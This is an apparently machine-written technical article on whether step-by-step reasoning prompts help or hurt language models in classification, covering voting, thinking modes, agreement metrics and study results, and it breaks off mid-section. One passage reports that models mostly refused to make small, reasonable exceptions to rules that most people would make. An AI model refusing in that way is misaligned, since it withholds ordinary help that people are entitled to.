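# Step-by-step reasoning prompts in classification: agreement with human labels, prediction collapse and sensitivity to irrelevant changes

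## How a language model assigns labels, with and without written reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning prompts, also called chain-of-thought prompts, are instructions to a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They raise scores in arithmetic and logic, often by a lot, and many people also use them for classification, which means giving each item in a collection one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier may label messages as spam or not spam, or loan applications as approve or refuse. The results of written reasoning in classification are mixed. It can lower the model's agreement with human labels, which are the labels that annotators or human decision-makers gave to the same items. It can also push predictions towards one label and make them depend more on details that should not matter.

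Suppose a language model is used to label this tweet as *sarcastic* or *not sarcastic*: "Three hours at the gate and now my bag is in Oslo. Best holiday ever." Someone writes a prompt (the text that the model receives) containing the tweet, an instruction and the two labels. The model continues the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a short script extracts the label from the continuation.

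### Prompts and modes

A *direct prompt* is an instruction to give the label without writing any reasoning first. For example, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) specified in *TextReasoningBench* that the output "must be exactly one label from the candidate set". A *reasoning prompt* adds an instruction to write out steps before the label. The text the model writes before the label is the *reasoning trace*. With a *label-first prompt*, the model gives the label and then an explanation.

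Reasoning prompts go back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which put worked examples with written-out steps before each question. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on school word problems. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step" and raised one GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

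Many newer models need no such sentence. In *thinking mode*, a model trained to reason produces a trace before its answer without being asked. Hybrid models offer both this mode and a non-thinking mode in a single set of weights. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 models put the trace in a block between an opening and a closing marker. To switch thinking off, the software inserts an empty, already closed block at the start of the model's turn, and training has made a plain answer the likely continuation. The flagship Qwen3 models learned both behaviours through fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the smaller models got them from the flagships. Switching thinking off can therefore fail, because it depends on a learned response to a few tokens.

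### The computation

Here x is the prompt, including the tweet, and y is a label. After a direct prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so gives each label a probability, p(y | x). For example, *sarcastic* might get 0.55 and *not sarcastic* 0.40, with the remaining 0.05 on text that is neither. *Sarcastic* is then the more probable label, and dividing its 0.55 by the two labels' combined probability of 0.95 gives it a graded score of about 0.58.

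A reasoning prompt puts a step in between. The model first samples a trace z, with probability p(z | x), and then a label with probability p(y | x, z), where the trace now counts as part of the input. Many traces are possible, so the overall chance of a label is a sum over all of them:

q(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over every trace z

Suppose half of all traces mention the clash between the lost bag and the praise, and 96% of those end in *sarcastic*. Another 30% contain a literal reading of the praise, and 10% of those end in *sarcastic*. The remaining 20% are inconclusive, and 45% of those end in *sarcastic*. The overall probability of *sarcastic* is then 0.48 + 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.60.

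One run of the prompt produces a single trace and label, which isn't enough to estimate this 0.60. Two independent runs on the same tweet disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Any test of whether an edit to the tweet changes its label therefore has a noise floor, which is the rate at which the label flips when the unedited tweet is run again. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model takes the most probable token at every step, makes runs far more repeatable but does not recover the sum, because the model follows only one of the possible traces.

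The direct prompt and the reasoning prompt are different texts, and q need not favour the same label as p. When a reasoning prompt changes a model's labels, the change comes either from a real difference between p and q or from chance, because each label is drawn from q only once.

Under a label-first prompt, the model writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot change it, though the request for an explanation is still part of x and may shift the probabilities a little. Wei and colleagues tested this order as a check on word problems with LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, and the solve rate was about the same as with direct answering. They also tried replacing the steps with a string of dots, which gives the model extra tokens to compute over but no content, and this did no better. On those problems, the benefit came from writing steps with content before the answer.

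The method of extracting the label from the text can change the measured effect of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues ran the model once to write the reasoning and again, with that reasoning in the prompt, to complete a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, their direct baseline scored 12.7% with a phrase specific to the answer format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is". The reasoning prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3%, respectively. Reasoning therefore raised accuracy by 42 points with the first phrase and lowered it by two with the second. Because 12.7% is far below chance on yes/no questions, many of the direct outputs probably did not parse as answers.

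### Voting over several traces

Anyone who wants the sum, and not one draw from it, can estimate it by sampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, draw many traces for the same input, discard the traces and keep the most frequent answer. The share of runs that end in a given label is an estimate of q for that label, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/K) for K runs. For the tweet and 40 runs, that is about 0.08. (Most people sample at a temperature below 1, in which case the estimate is of a somewhat sharpened version of q.)

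The votes need no weights, because more probable traces already turn up more often, and weighting each vote by the raw probability of its trace counts that probability twice. Wang and colleagues tried this weighting with PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems, and got 59.9% accuracy, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote.

Their tests include two ordinary classification tasks, both run with PaLM 540B. The e-SNLI labels record whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, while the RTE labels record only whether it follows.

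| Accuracy, PaLM 540B (2022) | e-SNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Reasoning prompt, one trace | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning prompt, vote over 40 traces | 88.4% | 86.3% |

Here a single trace lowered the score by about five points and voting more than recovered the loss, so part of the apparent harm from reasoning can come from relying on one trace. The vote used forty traces per item, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten give most of the gain.

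Voting reduces random variation in the label but doesn't change which label the model favors. If q is 0.60 for *sarcastic*, a vote over 5 traces returns that label 68% of the time, and a vote over 41 traces about 90% of the time. This improves agreement if the human label is *sarcastic*. If the human label is *not sarcastic*, the 41-trace vote cuts the chance of agreement from 40% for a single trace to about 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can find the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread over many values. This works for arithmetic, where many wrong answers are possible. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so more traces make agreement less likely on any item where q for the human label is below one half.

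### When a direct answer is not direct

Some models write out reasoning even when given a direct prompt, although comparisons of direct and reasoning prompts assume that they don't. *HyperThink* (2026) notes in its definition of non-thinking mode that the answer can still contain a step-by-step solution. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) calls the non-thinking setting of released hybrid models "a softened form of thinking". In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a second model to check the non-thinking outputs of three Qwen3 models on maths and science questions, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of them. However, the sample prompt they print includes the words "Please reason step by step", so in at least that example the model was told to reason even though thinking mode was off.

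Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured the problem more carefully. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3 on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They turned thinking off, except in Gemini, where they used the minimum setting because it can't be turned off completely. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the text before each answer contained an actual inference, such as a comparison or a calculation, rather than a lead-in or a restatement of the question. Five people independently labelled a sample of 600 outputs and agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

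| Outputs with visible inference, thinking off | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 5% | 46% | 99.7% |
| Strict instruction to answer without any reasoning | 0.1% | 5% | 62% |

Marking a tweet as sarcastic or not is a yes/no question, and models given a direct prompt mostly answer such questions without visible reasoning. Tasks with more labels look more like multiple choice, where the average rate of visible reasoning hides large differences between models and subjects. On four-option humanities questions, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 4% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 83%. On science and maths questions in the same format, Qwen3-32B did so in 60%.

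Both the format and the content of a question seem to affect whether a model writes out its reasoning. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a set of questions with numeric answers in three formats, still with thinking off. Visible inference appeared in 90% of answers when the question was open, in 87% when it was multiple choice and in 37% when it was yes/no ("Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?"). The same model showed none on the ordinary yes/no questions, which concern facts and short passages. A classification task that requires counting or checking a chain of conditions may therefore lead a model to write out steps even when there are only two labels.

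The strict instruction has little effect on accuracy in two-label tasks, with mean accuracy on yes/no questions staying near 85%. It can lower accuracy when there are more options. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. A "direct" score on such a task, taken without the strict instruction, therefore already includes some of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gap between direct and reasoning prompts is too small.

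A blunter method is to write the start of the model's answer ("The answer is") and let the model complete it. Lei and colleagues tried this on four models, and mean accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 84% to 75%. Much of the fall came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 56%, while the Qwen models scored 77–84%. Across all tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the answer field empty, unclosed or unreadable in a third of its outputs. These are failures of format more than of judgement, but in a table of results they would look like poor classification.

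Gemini-3-Flash never gave a strictly answer-only response, in any format. Responses were counted as failures if the provider signaled hidden reasoning, even when the visible text contained no reasoning, so this result doesn't show that Gemini wrote out its steps. For closed models, outsiders can usually verify only that no reasoning is visible, not that none took place.

Further training can also bring reasoning back in non-thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained small Qwen3 models on maths problems in this mode, rewarding correct final answers. The 8B model's score on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. When the researchers reset the part of the model's internal activations that separates the two modes to its values before this training, 75% of the improvement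 disappeared. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, pushed activations back towards the original non-thinking state in nine trained versions of three models, and attribute between 42% and 79% of the gains to the return of thinking. Both results come from competition maths, where reasoning helps a lot, and the effect on a labelling task could be much smaller. Still, a fine-tuned model in non-thinking mode can't be assumed to assign labels without reasoning first, and the length of its outputs is easy to check.

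### Measures of agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's label matches the human label. The *base rate* of a label is the share of items that truly carry it, usually estimated from the human labels. Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tweets are sarcastic, a base rate of 0.20. A program that labels every tweet "not sarcastic" has an accuracy of 0.80. A classifier that finds 140 of the 200 sarcastic tweets and wrongly flags 140 of the other 800 is right on 140 + 660 = 800 tweets, so its accuracy is also 0.80.

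*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, or accuracy. E is the agreement expected if the model and the humans each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the program that always outputs "no", E = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, which equals A, so kappa is 0. The classifier outputs "yes" 280 times, so E = 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.632 and kappa is 0.168 / 0.368, or 0.46.

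*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision, the share of items given the label that should have it, with recall, the share of items that should have the label that were given it. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct uses of the label, FP the number of wrong uses and FN the number of misses.

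The *modal share* is the fraction of predictions that fall on the most frequently predicted label. Calculating it requires no human labels. A value near 1 can indicate *prediction collapse*, in which the model gives nearly every input the same label, but it must be compared with the base rate, because if 2% of tweets were sarcastic, a perfect classifier would have a modal share of 0.98.

| 1,000 tweets, 200 sarcastic | Always "no" | Classifier |
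|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic tweets found | 0 | 140 |
| Other tweets wrongly flagged | 0 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "yes" / for "no" | 0 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |
| Modal share | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Kappa also depends on the base rate. A classifier that finds 70% of sarcastic tweets and wrongly flags 17.5% of the others has a kappa of about 0.53 when half the tweets are sarcastic, but about 0.22 when only 5% are. A lower kappa on another dataset therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at classifying individual cases.

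All these figures except the modal share measure agreement with human labels, which are judgements and can be wrong. In one of the tweet collections that Guo and colleagues use, the people who wrote the tweets labelled them for sarcasm, so the labels record what the writers intended. Outside readers can only label their impression of a tweet, and they may miss a joke. Similarly, a loan officer's refusal records a decision under one bank's policy, perhaps made in a hurry. When a model disagrees with such a label, it may have misread the case or read it better than the person did, and neither kappa nor macro-F1 can distinguish these possibilities.

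## Agreement with human labels, task by task

Published comparisons of direct and reasoning prompts report results ranging from large losses to large gains. The results vary partly because the tasks differ and partly because some studies changed other things along with the reasoning.

### Financial news

The Financial PhraseBank contains 4,845 sentences from news articles about companies. Between five and eight people with knowledge of finance labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, depending on how they expected the share price to react, and the majority label counts as correct. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, gave all the sentences to OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. They compared a direct prompt, prompts for brief and longer reasoning, and a label-first prompt, all without worked examples. Because 59% of the sentences are neutral, they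 scored the results by macro-F1.

The dataset also records how many annotators chose the majority label, which shows how clear each sentence was to people.

| Macro-F1, by share of annotators who agreed | 50–65% | 66–74% | 75–99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 627 | 765 | 1,191 | 2,262 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4.1, label first | 0.537 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.830 |
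| GPT-4.1, brief reasoning | 0.504 | 0.591 | 0.635 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4.1, long reasoning | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.650 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.561 | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o, label first | 0.560 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o, long reasoning | 0.505 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.866 |

With brief reasoning, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.05 on the most contested sentences and 0.11 on the unanimous ones, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.01 and 0.05. The drop was largest where people found the label obvious, perhaps because a model that already has the right label can only move away from it. Long reasoning in GPT-4o was an exception, with a drop of 0.06 on the most contested sentences and 0.03 on the unanimous ones. Neither model did better with reasoning than with the direct prompt at any level of human agreement, although Vamvourellis and Mehta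 suggest that reasoning might help modestly in ambiguous cases.

With the label-first prompt, GPT-4.1's score on unanimous sentences fell from 0.890 to 0.830, although the explanation came after the label and could not affect it. That drop is a little over half of the loss from brief reasoning, and the proportion is about the same for GPT-4o. So much of the apparent harm arose without any reasoning before the label, presumably from the request for an explanation or from other differences in wording.

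Most of GPT-4.1's additional errors were neutral sentences that it labelled positive. It did this to 24% of neutral sentences with the direct prompt and 36% with brief reasoning, while GPT-4o's share rose only from 20% to 22%. People also find this boundary hard. Annotators agreed 75% of the time when choosing between positive and neutral, compared with 99% between positive and negative. Some of the model's disagreements with the human label are defensible. Annotators generally counted even a 1% rise in sales as positive, while long traces sometimes ended in *neutral* or *negative* because so small a gain might not matter. The labels record what people expected the share price to do, not what it did, so the study can't show whether the annotators or the model were right.

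The third model, o3-mini, reasons internally under every prompt, so it was never tested without reasoning. With the direct prompt it scored 0.797 on unanimous sentences, close to GPT-4.1's score with reasoning. This fits the idea that reasoning lowers agreement here, but o3-mini is also a smaller model with different training.

Longer outputs went with lower scores. GPT-4.1 with long reasoning scored 0.820 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest outputs and 0.490 on the fifth with the longest. Harder sentences probably lead to longer reasoning, though, which may explain part of the drop. Even with the label-first prompt, where the length of the explanation can't influence the label, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.773 to 0.697 between the same two groups.

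### Topics, question types and irony

Guo and colleagues ran a broader test in TextReasoningBench, with nine models and five datasets. They ran every combination five times between December 2025 and February 2026. They tested the direct prompt, the reasoning prompt, a vote over several traces, a long form of reasoning and three methods that combine many fragments of reasoning. In one of these three, tree of thoughts, the model writes several candidate next steps, rates them and continues from the best.

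The table averages their results for the plain reasoning prompt. The small models are GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and the large ones are GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.

| Change in macro-F1 from direct to reasoning prompt (points out of 100) | Labels | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
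| Question types (TREC) | 6 | −6.1 | +1.0 |
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Irony in tweets (SemEval-2018) | 2 | +8.2 | −0.4 |

The plain reasoning prompt adds about a point at best on large models, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained around three points on topics and question types. GPT-5.2 lost 1.2 points on topics and changed by less than 0.4 on the other three tasks. The long form of reasoning had larger effects in both directions. On irony, it raised Kimi-K2 from 71.6 to 80.1 and lowered Qwen3-Max from 79.0 to 75.5.

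Results for small models were much less predictable. Qwen3-8B gained 5.6 points on news topics and lost 5.9 on question types, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.4 on question types.

Tree search sharply lowered scores on topic labels. GPT-4o-mini fell from 82.8 to 48.0 on news topics and from 85.4 to 53.5 on question types. Among the large models, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.5 to 65.4 on news topics, though GPT-5.2 hardly changed. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to noise from the branching and to errors carried from step to step, but they did not test this separately. Their explanation can't be complete, because the same search raised GPT-4o-mini's score on irony from 66.7 to 75.5.

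*MYOPIA* (2026) tested a related method on images. Models classified traffic signs, handwritten digits and everyday objects by descending a tree of categories, with one question at each fork. This did worse than a single direct question in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a pilot with GPT-4o, adding the full list of classes at every fork changed accuracy by between −5 and +4 points, leaving it well below that of the direct question. The descent is greedy, so a wrong choice near the top of the tree permanently rules out the right label.

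All these methods use more tokens than a direct prompt. Judging by Guo and colleagues' figures for macro-F1 per token on news topics, GPT-5.2 used 2.6 times as many tokens with a reasoning prompt, 13 times as many with a vote and 20 times as many with tree search. For Gemma-3-4B, the multiples were 18, 68 and nearly 400. Tree search also lowered both models' accuracy.

### Film reviews, product reviews and emotions

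In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested whether reasoning helps as the number of labels grows. They used IMDB film reviews with two labels, Amazon product reviews with five, and social media comments from GoEmotions with 27. They report that reasoning lowers F1 by up to 19.9 points on two-label sentiment and raises it by up to 16.0 points on emotions.

The 16.0 is the gain of one model, Magistral-24B, when its thinking mode was switched on, while the 19.9 is the gap on IMDB between two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from V3 to reason. R1 scored 78.0 without examples in the prompt, but with a few examples it scored 99.3, the same as V3. R1 could therefore evidently judge film reviews, and its low score more likely reflects a problem with the labels or the output format.

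Huang and Wang also ran seven models with thinking on and off, which is a cleaner test. They compared the two settings without examples and with whichever number of examples worked best, giving 14 comparisons per dataset. The averages in the table are for the runs without examples.

| Same model, thinking off and on | Labels | Mean F1, off | Mean change, on | Comparisons won by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
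| Film reviews | 2 | 96.7 | +0.5 | 9 of 14 |
| Product reviews | 5 | 73.3 | +0.5 | 6 of 14 |
| Emotions | 27 | 32.5 | +4.3 | 12 of 14 |

On this evidence, thinking helps with many fine-grained emotions, and it still helps when the prompt includes examples (by 3.4 points on average). It doesn't consistently hurt two-way sentiment classification. The evidence of harm on film reviews comes from comparisons between different models. Huang and Wang compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on its outputs with the models they were built from, and the original models did as well or better every time. But the further training changed more than whether the models reasoned. When Huang and Wang read the outputs, they did find reasoning traces that focused on small flaws in clearly positive reviews and occasionally ended in the wrong label.

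Even with thinking off, every prompt asked for a label followed by a brief explanation, so this condition was not quite a direct prompt. The financial results suggest that such a request can itself lower agreement. Thinking also slowed labelling. In the most extreme case, Magistral took 54 times as long per emotion label, for a gain of 8.8 points.

### Clinical notes and contracts

The largest number of score drops comes from a medical study. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from hospital records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. One prompt asked only for the final answer, and the other asked the model to work step by step first. The reasoning prompt lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The other 13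 models improved by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues then tried four alternative pairs of prompts for each task on four models, and the effect was in the same direction.

The averages combine classification with the extraction of names and events, question answering and summarising, so "82 of 95" does not mean that 82 models became worse classifiers. The count also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before answering under either prompt. Six Qwen3 models were tested in both thinking and non-thinking mode. With the answer-only prompt, all six scored roughly 2 to 6 points higher with thinking on; Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with thinking and 33.9 without. With thinking on, also asking for written steps lowered the score of all six.

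On the same clinical tasks, reasoning in thinking mode helped, while asking a model to write out steps in its answer hurt. One possible reason is that a longer answer gives the model more chances to break the format that the scoring script expects. Wu and colleagues limited one of their analyses to models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time under the reasoning prompt, which implies that some models did not.

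Wu and colleagues grouped the models by their score with the direct prompt and found that weaker groups lost more, in an almost perfectly linear relationship (R² = 0.973). Individual models followed this trend less closely. Qwen3-32B lost 6.5 points in non-thinking mode, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained 2.2.

Wu and colleagues also examined trace length and allowed for difficulty by comparing the two prompts on the same items. The relative loss still grew with length. In GPT-4o, it rose from about 5% for the shortest traces to 15% for the longest. This is better evidence against long traces than the financial study provides, although some items could be hard specifically for step-by-step reasoning and produce long traces for that reason.

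The error analysis used OpenAI's o3 to check traces from four models on three tasks based on hospital records (one on predicting death and two on diagnosis). It flagged claims without support in the record or in medical knowledge, omissions of important facts, and reasoning too incomplete to justify the answer. Unsupported claims appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's traces and in 23–28% of those from Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Me-LLaMA-70B, a model trained for medicine. Me-LLaMA also omitted important facts in 88% of its traces, compared with 3% or less for the others. A clinician who checked a sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the faults o3 flagged, and noted cases where a trace treated a past illness as current. That check doesn't show how many faults o3 missed.

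Two further patterns suggest that the reasoning was weakly grounded in the record. Traces that ended in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations. Reasoning lowered scores less when the trace covered more of the medical concepts in the input. These are plausible causes of the lower scores, but the error counts do not show how many of the faulty traces came from items the model got right with the direct prompt.

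Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ContractEval* that thinking mode usually made Qwen3 models worse at contract review. Given a contract and a question, such as when the agreement takes effect, the model had to quote the relevant clause or answer that there was none. In four of five comparisons with and without thinking, thinking lowered F1, for example from 0.473 to 0.387 for the 14B model and from 0.411 to 0.075 for the 4B model. In the fifth, the ordinary 8B model's F1 rose from 0.530 to 0.540.

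Part of this loss comes from the scoring rule. Thinking made all five models less likely to answer wrongly that there was no relevant clause; for the 14B model, the rate fell from 17% to 12%. But an answer counted as correct only if it contained the entire passage the dataset's annotators had marked. The models found clauses more often but quoted too little of them, an error that can't occur in a task with one-word labels.

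In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), a reasoning prompt made a classifier worse by one measure and better by another. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model's scores rank patients with a disease above those without it, fell from 0.391 to 0.351. But the classifier had almost never predicted disease without the prompt. With it, the classifier made more positive predictions, so the share of true cases it found at the fixed threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.5% to 6.7%.

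### Exceptions to rules

Reasoning prompts slightly improve agreement with people on when to make an exception to a rule, a decision on which people and models differ greatly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) uses ten scenarios, each with a simple rule and six degrees of violation. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked you to pay no more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92% would buy it. The models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, mostly refused.

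DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compared the refusal rates of people and models in each of the 60 combinations of scenario and degree. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 45.3 percentage points. A reasoning prompt that led it through the policy and the exception in moral terms reduced the average difference to 40.6 points. The difference was statistically significant in all 60 combinations with the direct prompt and in 51 with the reasoning prompt.

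Training on human answers narrowed the gap between models and people far more than reasoning did. GPT-4o's gap fell from 42.6 points to 29.3 after training on people's yes/no decisions, and to 15.9 after training on only 50 of their written explanations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the decisions worked slightly better than the explanations, reducing the gap from 37.4 points to 16.2, compared with 21.9 for the explanations. The models apparently lacked information about how much leeway people allow, and their own reasoning supplied little of it.

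### Newer models as judges

Language models now often grade the output of other models, which is a classification task when the verdict is *correct* or *incorrect*. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge read a hard exam question, a candidate answer and the verified answer. Average accuracy over 600 items was 96.5%, and switching from medium to low reasoning effort changed it by 0.1 percentage points.

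Reasoning effort also had little effect on leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. The prompt and the choice of model mattered much more. A long, detailed prompt reduced leniency from 81% to 52%, and two judges built on different models differed by 23 points on average.

Reasoning has less chance to affect the verdicts in this design than in most labelling tasks. The judge was given the verified answer, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low effort with medium effort rather than with no reasoning. They also treated the judges' majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed, and decided only the remaining 47 items by hand. On those 47, the change in effort altered 13.5% of the verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the new verdicts were right about as often as the old ones. Some of those verdicts would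 probably have changed in a rerun with the same settings.

A broader test from the Wharton School also found that reasoning prompts matter less on models that already reason. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found small average gains for models without built-in reasoning, but also more variable answers and occasional errors on questions that the model otherwise got right. For reasoning models, the gains were marginal at best, and the prompts added considerable time.

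Small gains from a reasoning prompt can also mean that the model already reasoned under the direct prompt. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that when answers to direct prompts contained intermediate reasoning, their accuracy was within 5.9 points of the accuracy with a reasoning prompt on one set of maths problems and within 7.5 points on another.

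### Which tasks gain

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks, while Vamvourellis and Mehta conclude that quick, intuitive answers match people better on them. Most of this conflict disappears when each model's scores are considered separately. In TextReasoningBench, two models account for the small models' large average gain on irony.

With the direct prompt, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B labelled 47% and 49% of the irony tweets correctly, slightly worse than a coin toss. Reasoning raised Gemma's macro-F1 from 40 to 60 and Qwen's from 44 to 66. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70 to 62, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 66. With reasoning, all four models therefore scored between 60 and 66, and the pattern was similar on the sarcasm tweets. Among the large models, only DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more than 0.2 points on irony. Reasoning seems to have corrected a fault in Gemma's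 and Qwen's direct answers, but there is little sign that it made models in general better at recognising irony.

Thinking can also help on one subjective task and hurt on another within the same benchmark. In *PerSo* (2026), which tests models on persuasive conversations, thinking raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on emotions from 41.0% to 48.8%. On speakers' intentions, it lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 73.8% to 66.5%, and the other two sizes also lost a little. Judging intentions is about as subjective as judging emotions, so subjectivity alone is a poor predictor of whether thinking helps.

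The number of labels explains the results somewhat better. It fits the results of Huang and Wang and those of *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), in which a reasoning prompt raised nine models' mean macro-F1 by 0.022 on hateful memes with two labels and by 0.079 on Arabic propaganda memes with four. But small models in TextReasoningBench gained when sorting texts into four topics and lost when sorting questions into six types. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports lower accuracy with a reasoning prompt on every dataset it covers, all of which have many similar-looking classes. Weighing words against each other in writing may help a model distinguish 27 emotions, whereas a model may lose visual details when it puts them into words.

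Model size also matters, at least at the extremes. On a five-way classification of astronomical events in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), thinking added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, made no clear difference for Qwen3.5-35B and made the 4B version much worse. The clinical results show a similar pattern. However, GPT-4.1 lost twice as much from reasoning as the older GPT-4o on financial sentences with unanimous labels, and on a *PerSo* task about behaviour, the 4B model gained from thinking while the two larger ones lost. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes in its reasoning, but sound reasoning can still lead to a label that people did not choose.

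The direct prompt's errors are the best single clue to whether thinking will help. On Huang and Wang's product reviews, thinking helped the three models that scored below 72 without it and hurt the four that scored above 74. Some of that pattern could be chance, because a score that is low by bad luck tends to rise on a second attempt. But chance can't explain the 20-point gains on irony, where repeated runs of the same condition had standard deviations of 1.5 points or less.

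Reasoning does not always help when a model's direct score is low. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.55 on the most contested financial sentences, and reasoning did not help, probably because the annotators were divided and reasoning could not show which label most of them chose. Gemma-3-4B had the lowest direct score on question types, and reasoning lowered it by six points. Reasoning appears to help when a model can tell the cases apart but does not do so in its direct answers.

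If so, worked examples should correct the same fault, and they often do. Magistral's score on product reviews rose from 66.1 to 78.3 with thinking alone and to 81.6 with examples alone. Adding thinking to the examples lowered the score by 0.9 points. *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a similar result for classifying software changes by type, where examples improved the labels but a reasoning prompt did not.

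## Why written reasoning can lead away from the human label

There are four main explanations for why a reasoning prompt sometimes lowers agreement with human labels. Some categories may be hard to put into words. When the prompt contains examples, a written rule may work less well than the pattern the model picks up from them without stating it. The trace may follow a stock argument that changes little with the evidence. Or the label may already be fixed when the trace begins, so the trace only justifies it. Researchers have tested all four explanations, but mostly on different tasks, so the results are hard to compare.

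### Categories that are hard to put into words

People can learn some categories without being able to describe them. In artificial grammar experiments, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They can tell which ones do but can't explain how, and in some of these experiments they did worse when they had to put the rules into words.

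Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings like this to predict where reasoning prompts would make models perform worse. They took six kinds of task that people do worse when they think verbally and built larger versions for the models of the time. For the grammar task, they generated 100 random grammars. They gave a model 15 strings from one grammar and asked whether a new string belonged to it. Half of the new strings had one wrong letter.

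In the face task, a model was given an image of a face and had to find the same person among five other images. Everyone pictured in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so an ordinary verbal description could not single out the right person.

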